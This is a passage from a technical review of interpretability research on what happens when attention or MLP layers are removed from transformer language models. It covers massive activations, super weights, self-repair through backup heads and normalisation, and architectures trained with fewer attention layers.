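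### The two ends of the model

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed parts of the last block from Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity on 100 text samples from books.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Last attention layer | 7.65 |
| Last MLP layer | 12.35 |
| Whole last block | 13.37 |

The last MLP layer matters far more than the attention layer beside it, and more than many other MLP layers. In a second test, Men and colleagues removed the five lowest-scoring blocks from a version of the same model with less precise weights. Perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42, a factor of 1.4, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.2%. Removing only the last MLP layer raised perplexity by a factor of 1.6, more than removing these five blocks, each of which contains an MLP layer.

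Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP layer works with the output matrix as part of the classifier that chooses the next token. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that late MLP neurons raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Being close to the output can't fully explain the layer's importance, because the last attention layer is almost as close and the model hardly needs it. The test measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show how often the model's top choice changed.

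The first MLP layer plausibly does a similar job at the other end of the model, as part of the extended embedding that Lad and colleagues see in the first block. It receives a token's embedding plus whatever the first attention layer has added, so much of its output may depend only on the token itself. For the first token of a text, all of its output does, because that token can attend only to itself, so a lookup table could replace the whole first block at that position.

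Most of the evidence concerns the first block as a whole. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting the first block seriously hurt performance, while deleting any other single block, including the last, barely raised perplexity. The importance of the last MLP layer in Llama-2-7B may therefore not extend to every model. Kim and colleagues found that removing the first attention layer alone also does great harm, so the first block's importance poorly explains why MLP layers in general matter more than attention layers.

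How much the layers at either end of the model affect the main results depends on how researchers chose which layers to remove. Tyukin and colleagues always removed the last MLP layer in their main experiment, which may explain much of the damage they found. Removing that layer probably explains little of the damage that He and colleagues found, because layers at both ends usually get high importance scores and so tend to be kept.

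Models also need some of their attention layers. When He and colleagues removed 8 attention layers at random from Mistral-7B, its average over four tasks fell from 67.0 to 49.6, compared with 66.9 when they chose the layers by importance score. They also tried a faulty score that compares a layer's input with its output alone, leaving out the residual stream to which the output is added. Removing four attention layers chosen this way lowered the average to 39.4, while removing four MLP layers lowered it to 31.2, about what guessing would give. Removing MLP layers still did more damage, but a bad choice of four layers of either type greatly reduced performance.

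### Very large values from a few early MLP layers

In most large language models, a few values in the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. Mingjie Sun and colleagues called these values "massive activations" in 2024. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they appear at the first token, and in some models at punctuation or similar tokens, always in the same few dimensions.

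Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early layers, usually MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks, the MLP layer in the seventh block writes them. They stay in the stream because every layer adds to it, and the middle layers add 100 to 1,000 times less in those dimensions. The MLP layers of the last two blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the cancelling layer is in the second-to-last block, so cancellation doesn't explain why the last MLP layer matters so much there.

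The large values come from a multiplication inside the MLP layer. In Llama and Qwen models, an MLP layer multiplies its input by two matrices, called gate and up, and then multiplies the two results together, number by number. In the layers that write massive activations, certain rows of the two matrices point in nearly the same direction, so the layer effectively squares one quantity:

output in dimension k ≈ λ × (s · h)²

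Here h is the normalised input, s is a particular direction, and λ is a large constant. An input that matches s ten times as strongly produces an output 100 times as large. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found the same kind of multiplication in an early MLP layer of Llama-3.2-3B.

The first token reliably matches s because it attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text. Sun and colleagues tested seven models and found that in all of them, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first.

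These large values make the first token's residual stream vector almost the same after normalisation, whatever the token is. Suppose the vector is (2000, 1000, 3, −2) in one text and (2000, 1000, −4, 1) in another. Scaled to length 1, both are about (0.89, 0.45, 0.00, 0.00). The token's key vector is then nearly the same too, so a head can learn queries that always match it, which turns the token into an attention sink.

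Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this link by setting the output of the first MLP layer in Llama-3-8B to zero, but only at the first token. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave that token at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally, 85% to 100% of heads in the layers with sinks were sink heads. After the change, no layer had any. In models such as Pythia-410M, several layers build up the large values in stages, and removing one stage had only part of the effect. So deleting a single MLP layer can change where attention goes in nearly every later block, though the experiment didn't measure the effect on the model's answers.

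Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the damage in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They worked with Qwen3-4B, where the MLP layer in the seventh block writes the large values. In later attention layers, they blanked out part or all of the first token's input but left the residual stream unchanged.

| Share of the first token's attention input blanked | Average over five question-answering tasks |
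|---|---|
| None | 64.4 |
| 10% to 70% | 64.6–64.9 |
| All | 37.9 |
| All, with the model fine-tuned under this condition | 62.2 |

Blanking everything reduced accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing, since each question has two options. Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. The damage must have come largely from the later layers relying on an input that was no longer there, because the model could learn to work without it.

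The collapse also depended on the model and task. In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics, blanking everything left the GSM8K score at about 21% and lowered the score on another mathematics test only from 43.0 to 38.3. Shi and colleagues don't explain why this version held up so much better.

Training experiments support the fine-tuning result. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Adding a second normalisation after each layer cut the largest activations from 3,818 to 520. The resulting model had about as many attention sinks as the standard one, and its perplexity was slightly better, at 9.8 compared with 10.1. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports sinks in a model without the usual sudden jump in activations. A model can therefore have sinks and predict well without massive activations, but one that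 has learned to use massive activations may fail when they are removed.

Removing an MLP layer that writes massive activations thus does harm largely because the model loses values that are almost the same for every input and so carry little information about the text. Ordinary mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average over all tokens, wouldn't restore them. If a layer writes 2,000 at the first of 2,048 tokens and nothing elsewhere, that average is only about 1. The replacement would have to use a separate average for the first position.

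### Single weights that a model can't lose

The damage can sometimes be traced to individual weights. In 2024, Yu and colleagues used the term "super weights" for single weights whose removal badly damages a model. Sun and colleagues similarly found a few abnormally large entries in the final matrices of the MLP layers that write massive activations.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tried to replicate the finding on ten models by setting suspected super weights to zero. The effect appeared again in OLMo and other models from the original study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the largest weights was harmless, even though Qwen's largest weights (1.20) were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83). Size alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight. Qwen and Gemma may still have super weights, because a weight's effect also depends on the activations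 it multiplies.

Where super weights exist, a layer's parameter count is a poor guide to how much harm its removal will do. The importance score may also miss the harm, because it is an average over all tokens and a large change at the first token alone hardly affects it. Early layers usually score high anyway, which makes them less likely to be removed. Still, if the eight removed layers included one with a super weight, that alone could cause a collapse like the one He and colleagues reported for Mistral-7B. Their published results don't settle whether this happened.

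### Telling tokens apart

He and colleagues offer another explanation in the 2026 version of their study. They say that dropping MLP layers causes a catastrophic loss of performance because it severely impairs the model's ability to distinguish between tokens. The 2024 preprint does not test this idea.

Removing an MLP layer could plausibly do more damage because the layer can push apart token vectors that attention has made more alike. For example, the token vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If an MLP layer adds (0, 5) when the second number is positive and (0, −5) when it is negative, the vectors become (10, 6) and (10, −6), and their similarity falls to 0.47. Without that layer, it would be harder for later attention heads to attend to one token and not the other.

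One experiment in the preprint fits this explanation. He and colleagues gave a long-context version of Llama-2-7B between one and five labelled examples of each of 77 kinds of banking query, up to 14,000 tokens in all, and asked it to classify a new query. The intact model's accuracy averaged 65.6% across the different prompt lengths, compared with 48.0% without 8 attention layers and 39.0% without 8 MLP layers. Removing MLP layers did more harm even though the task depends on moving information between tokens, since the model has to find the relevant examples among many similar ones. Blurred differences between tokens could explain this, but so could disrupted attention sinks or general damage to the model.

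The results for Llama-2-70B are harder to explain as a general loss of this ability. Without 16 of its 80 MLP layers, the model scored close to chance on BoolQ but as well as before on MMLU. If it could no longer tell tokens apart, it should have failed at both. The damage must have been more specific, at least with 16 layers removed.

Researchers could test He and colleagues' explanation by removing MLP layers in one model copy and attention layers in another until accuracy falls by the same amount, then comparing how similar the token vectors become. The explanation would gain support if only MLP removal made the vectors more alike, though the similarity might still be a side effect of the damage rather than its cause.

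### MLP layers that can be skipped or shared

Many individual MLP layers are about as dispensable as attention layers. Men and colleagues found that removing any one middle or later block except the last, including its MLP layer, did little harm to Llama-2-7B or Baichuan2-7B. Liu and colleagues report that skipping a few MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B had a negligible effect.

In *One Wide Feedforward Is All You Need* (2023), Pires and colleagues trained translation models in which all the encoder's blocks shared a single MLP and the decoder had none, and accuracy fell only modestly. The models were trained this way from the start, so the result shows that a model doesn't need a separate MLP in every block, but not that a model already trained with separate MLPs could work without them.

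Whether a model needs an MLP layer can also depend on the token. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports a test on Gemma-4, a Google model that accepts images and text. The researchers set the outputs of three neighbouring MLP layers to zero, sometimes only at image tokens, and measured the model's loss, which is how badly it predicted 80 correct answers. The intact model's loss was 0.653.

| MLP layers set to zero | At which tokens | Increase in loss |
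|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Image | 0.621 |
| 10–12 | Image | 0.082 |
| 13–15 | Image | 0.011 |
| 16–18 | Image | 0.026 |
| 19–21 | Image | 0.044 |
| 22–24 | Image | 0.040 |
| 19–21 | Text | 0.678 |

Zeroing MLP layers 19–21 did 15 times as much damage at text tokens as at image tokens. Zeroing layer 20 alone at image tokens even lowered the loss, to 0.595. The number of parameters is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

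A likelier explanation is that the model predicts its answer from text tokens, so the middle layers' changes to an image token can affect the answer only if attention later carries them to a text token. This fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that earlier tokens often need no further processing after the middle of the model. The test covers only one task, though, and zeroing the early MLP layers at image tokens did almost as much damage as zeroing the middle ones at text tokens.

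### Computation, size or scale?

MLP layers' larger size explains most or all of the extra damage from removing them in Llama-2-70B, but not in Llama-2-13B. The Gemma-4 results and super weights also show that a layer's parameter count is only a rough guide to how much it contributes.

MLP layers also affect the scale of the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a length of 50 late in the model, and the removed MLP layers had contributed a vector of length 30 at right angles to the rest. Without them, the stream has a length of 40, and after later layers rescale it, everything that remains is 25% stronger. If the removed layers were attention layers that had contributed a vector of length 5, the rest would be only 0.5% stronger. MLP outputs tend to be longer than attention outputs late in the model, so removing them should strengthen the rest more, even if they carried no useful information.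 It is unknown how much of the measured damage comes from this effect. Dropping MLP layers and then restoring the stream's original length would give an estimate.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence about computation with models they trained from scratch, including some in which they replaced every MLP layer.

| In place of the usual MLP layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Usual design | 10.1 |
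| Older two-matrix design | 10.1 |
| Additional attention layers | 10.8 |
| A single linear layer each | 12.5 |

Linear layers can rescale and mix the numbers in a token's vector, but they can't respond differently to different combinations of features, as a nonlinear layer can. The rise to 12.5 suggests that the nonlinear step in ordinary MLP layers is useful. Yet the model with only attention layers came much closer to the original's performance, and if its additional attention layers were ordinary-sized, it did so with fewer parameters. Attention can therefore take over much of the computation that MLP layers normally do, at least when a model is trained with only attention layers from the start.

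For models that already have both kinds of layer, patching a layer gives better evidence of its computation than deleting it. A patched layer still produces an output of a normal kind and size, so the result depends much less on missing constants or a changed scale. In the word-reconstruction experiment from the first chapter, patching the MLP output closed far more of the gap between failure and success than patching the attention output of the same block. This is good evidence that the MLP layer did the decisive computation in that task, which a drop in benchmark scores after removing the layer wouldn't have shown.

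## Were the removed layers idle, or did other layers take over?

When researchers disable a single attention layer or a few heads, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, and sometimes for nearly all of it. A harmless removal therefore doesn't prove that a layer was idle. The evidence is less clear when researchers remove dozens of attention layers at once. If such a cut does no harm, the dropped layers can't have been one another's only backups, but the remaining layers may still have compensated for them.

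### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that layer A adds 3 to the correct answer's score. Layer B adds nothing while A is present, but adds 2.5 when A is gone. Removing A costs 0.5, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs 3. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. The interaction measures what those tests miss:

interaction = loss from removing both − (loss from removing A + loss from removing B)

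Here it is 3 − (0.5 + 0) = 2.5. The table compares this case with two idle layers and with two layers that do the same work all the time.

| Layers A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicates, each adding 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B backs up A | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

These losses are changes in the answer's score, so they can be used to distinguish all three cases. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish duplicates from backups, as explained in the first chapter.

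Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three layers can supply the whole 3 points, removing one or two of them causes no loss, and the 3 points are lost only when all three are removed. The interaction can also be negative, meaning that removing both layers causes a smaller loss than the sum of the two single losses. This happens if B only processes what A supplies, because B is already useless once A is gone.

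### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured how other layers respond when one layer's output is replaced. They named their main finding the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual sentences that stopped just before the answer, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They multiplied each layer's output at the last token by the model's output matrix to get its direct contribution to the score of the model's top choice. They then replaced one layer's output at that token with its output on other prompts and measured the direct contributions of all later layers again.

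For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. When McGrath and colleagues disabled layers in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. On average, the repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

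That 70% combines two responses, and only one of them is other layers taking over. In the other, some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top choice lower it less when an attention layer that promotes this choice is missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 1. Without the attention layer, the MLP layer subtracts nothing, so the removal lowers the score by only 1 rather than 3, even though no other layer has taken over the attention layer's role.

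After removals in early layers, most of the response came from attention. By layer 22 of 32, the MLP response was larger, and at layer 23 it accounted for almost all of the change. Researchers mostly drop late attention layers, so the apparent repair in their models may largely come from MLP layers no longer pushing the answer down.

This release also produces a positive interaction. In the example, removing the MLP layer alone raises the score by 2, a loss of −2, and removing both layers lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 − 2) = 2. To tell a released MLP layer from a true backup, one has to remove it after removing the attention layer. The score then falls if the MLP layer was a backup and stays the same if it had only stopped subtracting.

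McGrath and colleagues changed one layer at a time, and only at the last token, which limits what their experiment can show about layer dropping. Dropping a layer deletes its output at every token, so a layer that could have taken over may also lose the information it needs to do so.

The model was trained without dropout or any other random disabling of components, which rules out an earlier suggestion that self-repair requires such training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor models that can tolerate the damage, but they have not tested this.

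### Repair by normalisation and by single neurons

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tests for the same effect in ordinary text. The study replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, then compared how much the correct next token's score changed with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

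When a single head was removed from the later layers of several model families, the rest of the model often compensated to some degree, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It restored almost nothing on some tokens, and on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing whole layers, as McGrath and colleagues did, was too drastic to give a clear pattern, but the effects of removing single heads turned out to be just as unpredictable.

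Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair. That model runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after those heads. Only the final normalisation does. It divides the residual stream by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

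change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the 0.5 lost.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct contribution on average. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. For one Pythia-160M head, which they chose to illustrate the effect, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token they examined, and resample ablation did so on 91% of them. Dropping a layer is zero ablation, so it probably often triggers this kind of repair.

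However, this kind of repair can't explain why accuracy holds up. The final normalisation multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the answers. It therefore can't correct the output when removing a layer makes a wrong answer score highest.

They also traced this effect to a few neurons in the last MLP layer, which had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied from text to text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

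Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for repair. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads at different depths can do the same task. The first one does it and signals that it is complete, so if that head is missing, the signal is missing too and a later head does the task instead. As this predicts, adding a head's own output to its input reduced the contribution of some heads. But Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that heads which attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have such backups.

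If the hypothesis holds for whole attention layers, a model could still perform a task after losing several of the layers that can do it, then fail when it loses the last one.

### Backups that look idle

A backup that has nothing to do in the intact model can look exactly like an idle component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with a small example:

score = base + q + (1 − q) × b

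q is 1 while the main component is present and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup is present. While q is 1, the last term is zero, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect either, because it doesn't appear in the formula. The backup and an irrelevant component can also have equally large outputs. The difference appears only once the main component is gone, because the score then depends entirely on b, so no test that examines each component only in the intact model can distinguish them. He and colleagues' importance score has this limitation because they compute all the scores before dropping anything.

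Gong and colleagues therefore remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by how much more damage the second removal does. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson used, where the model has to supply the right name. Earlier research had found three heads that do most of the copying of the right name, and eight backup heads. The table shows how much each group of heads directly adds to the right name's lead over the wrong one.

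| Heads | Intact model | Without the three main heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The model's actual lead for the right answer fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The known backup heads tripled their contribution, but they account for only about half of the repair by attention heads. The rest came from heads that had, on balance, lowered the right answer's lead before the removal. As in McGrath and colleagues' experiment, some components contributed more to the right answer while others reduced it less.

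To check that the backups mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other parts of the model must have offset the rest.

Testing heads one at a time in the intact model was almost useless for finding the eight backups, none of which ranked among the 20 most damaging removals out of 141 candidates. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the growth in damage instead, about six made the top 20. This ranking also put a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed three other heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

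The method predicted repair less well in other tasks. In 12 further tests, the correlation between the ranking and the measured repair was positive 11 times but averaged only 0.12.

### Takeover or standing opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components counteract a signal whenever it is present. Removing the signal ends this counteraction, which they say looks like self-repair but isn't a reaction to damage.

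The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' output gradually instead of deleting them. They call the setting the dose, λ, which is +1 at a neuron's normal output for a statement, −1 at its output for the paired statement, and 0 halfway between.

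Deleting a neuron can have very different effects on different texts. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Measured from the midpoint of 4, the signal is +2 for the true statement and −2 for the false one. Zero ablation sets the signal to −4 in both cases. On the true statement this is a dose of −2, since it reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, since it doubles the signal in its usual direction. Replacing the output with its average would remove the signal only if that average were near 4.

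The gradual doses allow a test that deletion doesn't. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should do nothing new until the signal is weak enough, and then respond. A standing opponent should respond in proportion to every change, which gives a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Ahmad and colleagues fitted this line to 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, using doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52 of those 68, which means they helped the verdict more as the signal weakened. The researchers call these 52 components counterweights. The lines also predicted the responses at doses of +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

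Gong and colleagues' data on the known backups show a similar pattern. They weakened the three main heads in steps of a quarter and measured the extra loss from also removing a backup head. This loss rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

Other components may still take over. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so a component with a baseline of 2 and a slope of −1.5 counts as one. But it adds 0.5 to the right answer normally and 2 when the signal is gone, as a backup would. Their result is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism, at least for true-or-false verdicts, but weaker evidence against other components doing some of the missing work. They also chose the 81 components for weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the share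 of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

On both views, removing a layer can reduce performance by much less than the layer normally contributes. This holds whether other layers respond only when a layer is removed or the same mechanism also operates in the intact model.

### Do larger models repair less?

The title of Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues' *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that the largest models can lose the most attention layers. The researchers tested six Pythia models on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that fetch the right name to cut that name's lead by about 0.8, then traced what the rest of the model restored.

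| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by suppression heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP layers and normalisation | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
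| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to predict. After the damage, they lower it less, which offsets part of the drop in that score. A negative number in the last column means that the right name's lead was larger after the damage than before it.

The three smaller models recovered all of the loss, while 54% to 68% of it remained in the three larger ones. The main change comes between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models barely differ. There is only one trained model at each size, so the difference could be a general effect of scale or a peculiarity of these models.

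The larger models still respond to the damage. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model at their original outputs, the remaining loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88, so those heads had been limiting the damage. Yet all the heads outside the disabled and suppression groups together restored only 0.07. The researchers suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel out.

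These results are consistent with the finding that large models can lose attention layers with little harm, because the experiments remove different things. Gupta and colleagues disabled the heads that contribute most to the answer, whereas He and colleagues dropped the layers that change the residual stream least. A large model can have many layers that a task hardly uses and still compensate poorly for losing the few that the task does use.

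The measures also differ. The intact 12-billion-parameter model favoured the right name by an average of 4.32, so a loss of 0.58 would leave most of its answers unchanged. The model is more brittle in that more of the damage reaches its scores, but a multiple-choice benchmark might not show this brittleness.

If the same trend extends to models with 70 billion parameters, self-repair becomes a less likely explanation of their tolerance of layer removal, and idle or duplicated layers become a more likely one. But that is a large extrapolation from one task and models of at most 12 billion parameters. When Gupta and colleagues disabled a random half of the eligible heads, net repair was around zero on average and showed no steady trend with size. This result also counts against self-repair, although such a large cut disables many of the heads that could have compensated.

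### Many short paths

Veit and colleagues' explanation of why image classifiers survive deletions doesn't require other layers to take over. They compared a residual network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. In this comparison, each path through the network acts as one model, and each deletion removes half of the remaining paths.

As McGrath and colleagues note, Veit's group found that the paths with the most influence were short. Dropping 32 of Llama-2-70B's 160 attention and MLP layers at random leaves only about one path in four billion, but a path through three layers has a 51% chance of surviving, and a path through ten has a 10% chance. If a network relies on short paths, its top answer's lead over the alternatives would therefore shrink gradually, and its accuracy might not change until that lead was nearly gone.

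This is large-scale duplication, which agrees with McGrath and colleagues' observation that most attention layers hardly react when another is removed. But duplication can't be the whole explanation, because some layers do react and some contribute far more than others. Removing attention layers at random hurt Mistral-7B's performance far more than removing those with the lowest importance scores.

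### What a harmless cut rules out

Llama-2-70B scored almost as well without 32 of its 80 attention layers as with them. If two of those 32 layers had backed each other up and no other layer could do their work, dropping both would have done damage. For the tasks tested, the result is therefore strong evidence against the dropped layers having been backed up only by each other. It is little evidence about whether the 48 attention layers and 80 MLP layers that stayed backed them up.

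Only another attention layer can take over the work of fetching information from other tokens. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the layer that responded was two layers above the missing one. When Zhang and colleagues removed every attention layer from block 40 to block 70 of Llama-3-70B, they also removed the nearby attention layers that could have responded in this way. If the removed layers had been fetching information the model needed, attention in the last ten blocks would have had to fetch it instead, or attention below block 40 would already have had to supply it.

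The losses from incomplete repair would also add up across layers. Suppose each of 32 dropped layers had added 0.1 to the right answer's lead, and the remaining layers restored 70% of that. The lead would still shrink by 32 × 0.03, or about 1. This may change few answers on a multiple-choice test, so accuracy can stay the same without complete repair. Unchanged accuracy does suggest that the dropped layers' combined contribution on these tasks was small, mostly restored by other layers, or larger than the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

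### Why a sudden collapse is ambiguous

Removing 12 attention layers from Llama-3-8B reduced its performance only slightly, but removing four more reduced it much more. This pattern can occur whether the model ran out of layers that could take over for the removed ones or had none to begin with.

A model could have three interchangeable layers, any one of which can raise the right answer's score by 3. Removing the first two wouldn't change the score, and removing the third would lower it by 3. Another model could have two idle layers and one that always adds 3. If the importance measure ranks the idle layers lowest, they are removed first, and the losses are again 0, 0 and 3. The last layer was essential from the start in the second model, but became essential in the first only because the other two were removed.

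Changing the order in which layers are removed distinguishes the two cases. Removing the third layer alone from the intact model does no damage in the first case and 3 points of damage in the second. For Llama-3-8B, the test would drop only the four attention layers that come 13th to 16th in He and colleagues' removal ranking. The table gives the expected results of this test and two others.

| Test | Backups ran out | The last layers were always needed |
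|---|---|---|
| Drop only layers 13 to 16 in the removal order | Little damage | About as much damage as when they go last |
| Drop the first 12 and record what the remaining layers add | Some remaining layers add more than before | Little change |
| Drop the first 12 and hold the remaining layers at their original outputs | The answer's score falls | Little change |

The tests should measure the scores the model gives each answer as well as its accuracy. Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if no layer ever compensated for another, because each removal may slightly reduce the right answer's lead over the other answers, and accuracy drops only once that lead is gone. In that case, the lead would shrink steadily from the first removal.

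Holding layers at their original outputs also has a weakness, because those outputs come from the intact model and may contain information that the dropped layers supplied. A fall in the score would be convincing evidence that the remaining layers had been compensating, but a stable score would be less informative. Holding only a few layers suspected of compensating reduces the problem. Holding other layers in the same way, for comparison, would show whether the method itself harms performance. Fixing the normalisation scale would remove the part of the repair that comes from rescaling alone.

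Researchers have used versions of these controls on a smaller scale. McGrath and colleagues recorded later layers' contributions after disabling single layers. Gong and colleagues held individual heads at their original outputs and compared them with control heads, as did Gupta and colleagues. It is unclear whether anyone has applied these controls to a model with dozens of whole attention layers removed. The first test requires only the removal order and the software that produced the original curves.

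## What happens when models are trained with fewer attention layers?

Models trained with few attention layers can predict text about as well as ordinary ones if other layers replace the missing attention. Searches for efficient designs mostly keep attention in the lower half and cut it from the upper middle. But in one model with only a few attention layers, each one except the first matters more than the layers next to it.

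Deleting a layer shows whether a trained model relies on it, while training a model without the layer shows whether the architecture needs it. The results can differ in either direction. A trained model may depend on a layer that a model trained without it would not need, as with the MLP layers that write massive activations. Conversely, a layer may be harmless to delete only because the model has many others like it.

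### Moving attention layers down

Transformers alternate attention and MLP layers by convention. Press, Smith and Levy (2019) saw no reason to expect this order to be the best, so in *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* they trained 20 language models, each with 16 attention layers and 16 MLP layers in a random order. Each model had about 200 million parameters in its layers and was trained on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Seven of the 20 did at least as well as the average model with alternating layers. In another 20 models, the number of each kind of layer also varied, while the total number of parameters stayed the same. Four of these beat the average alternating model.

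The better models tended to have more attention layers in the lower half and more MLP layers in the upper half. Press and colleagues used this pattern to design the sandwich transformer, which starts with a run of attention layers, alternates between the two types in the middle, and ends with an equally long run of MLP layers.

| Order of layers, from the bottom up | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Alternating (five runs) | 18.25–19.13, average 18.65 |
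| Best random order of 16 attention and 16 MLP layers | 18.19 |
| Best random mixture (12 attention and 18 MLP layers) | 18.12 |
| 6 attention, 10 alternating pairs, 6 MLP (five runs) | average 17.98 |
| 16 attention, then 16 MLP | 18.82 |

The model in the last row is designed to match the two-phase account, with all its attention layers before its MLP layers. It predicts about as well as a model with alternating layers, so a strict division into gathering and then processing information is possible, at least at this size. But this doesn't show that ordinary models divide their work this way, and the best sandwich model kept ten alternating pairs of layers in the middle.

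Reordering layers into the sandwich design lowered perplexity on a collection of books from 11.89 to 10.83, but made no significant difference to English-to-German translation. Press and colleagues also found that models with the same layer order had more similar attention patterns than models with different orders. Heads evidently learn different behaviour when the layers around them change, so a late attention layer in one design may have no counterpart in another.

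### Replacing attention layers with MLP layers

The sandwich transformer has as many attention layers as the ordinary design. Mandava, Migacz and Fit-Florea (2020), in *Pay Attention When Required*, tested how many a model needs. They used a search method that chooses an attention layer, an MLP layer or nothing at each of 32 positions. During training, each position outputs a weighted mixture of the three options, and the weights are learned along with the rest of the model. They then keep the option with the largest weight at each position and train the resulting model from scratch.

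Mandava and colleagues ran the search six times. The resulting models had fewer attention layers than usual and, on average, less than one in the final third. From this, they derived the rule that about one layer in five should be an attention layer, and that these should be spread evenly over the first two thirds of the model. They called the result the PAR transformer, after the title of their paper. The 32-layer version has 6 attention layers instead of 16, and the other 26 are MLP layers.

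| Model and test | Attention layers: ordinary / PAR | Score: ordinary / PAR |
|---|---|---|
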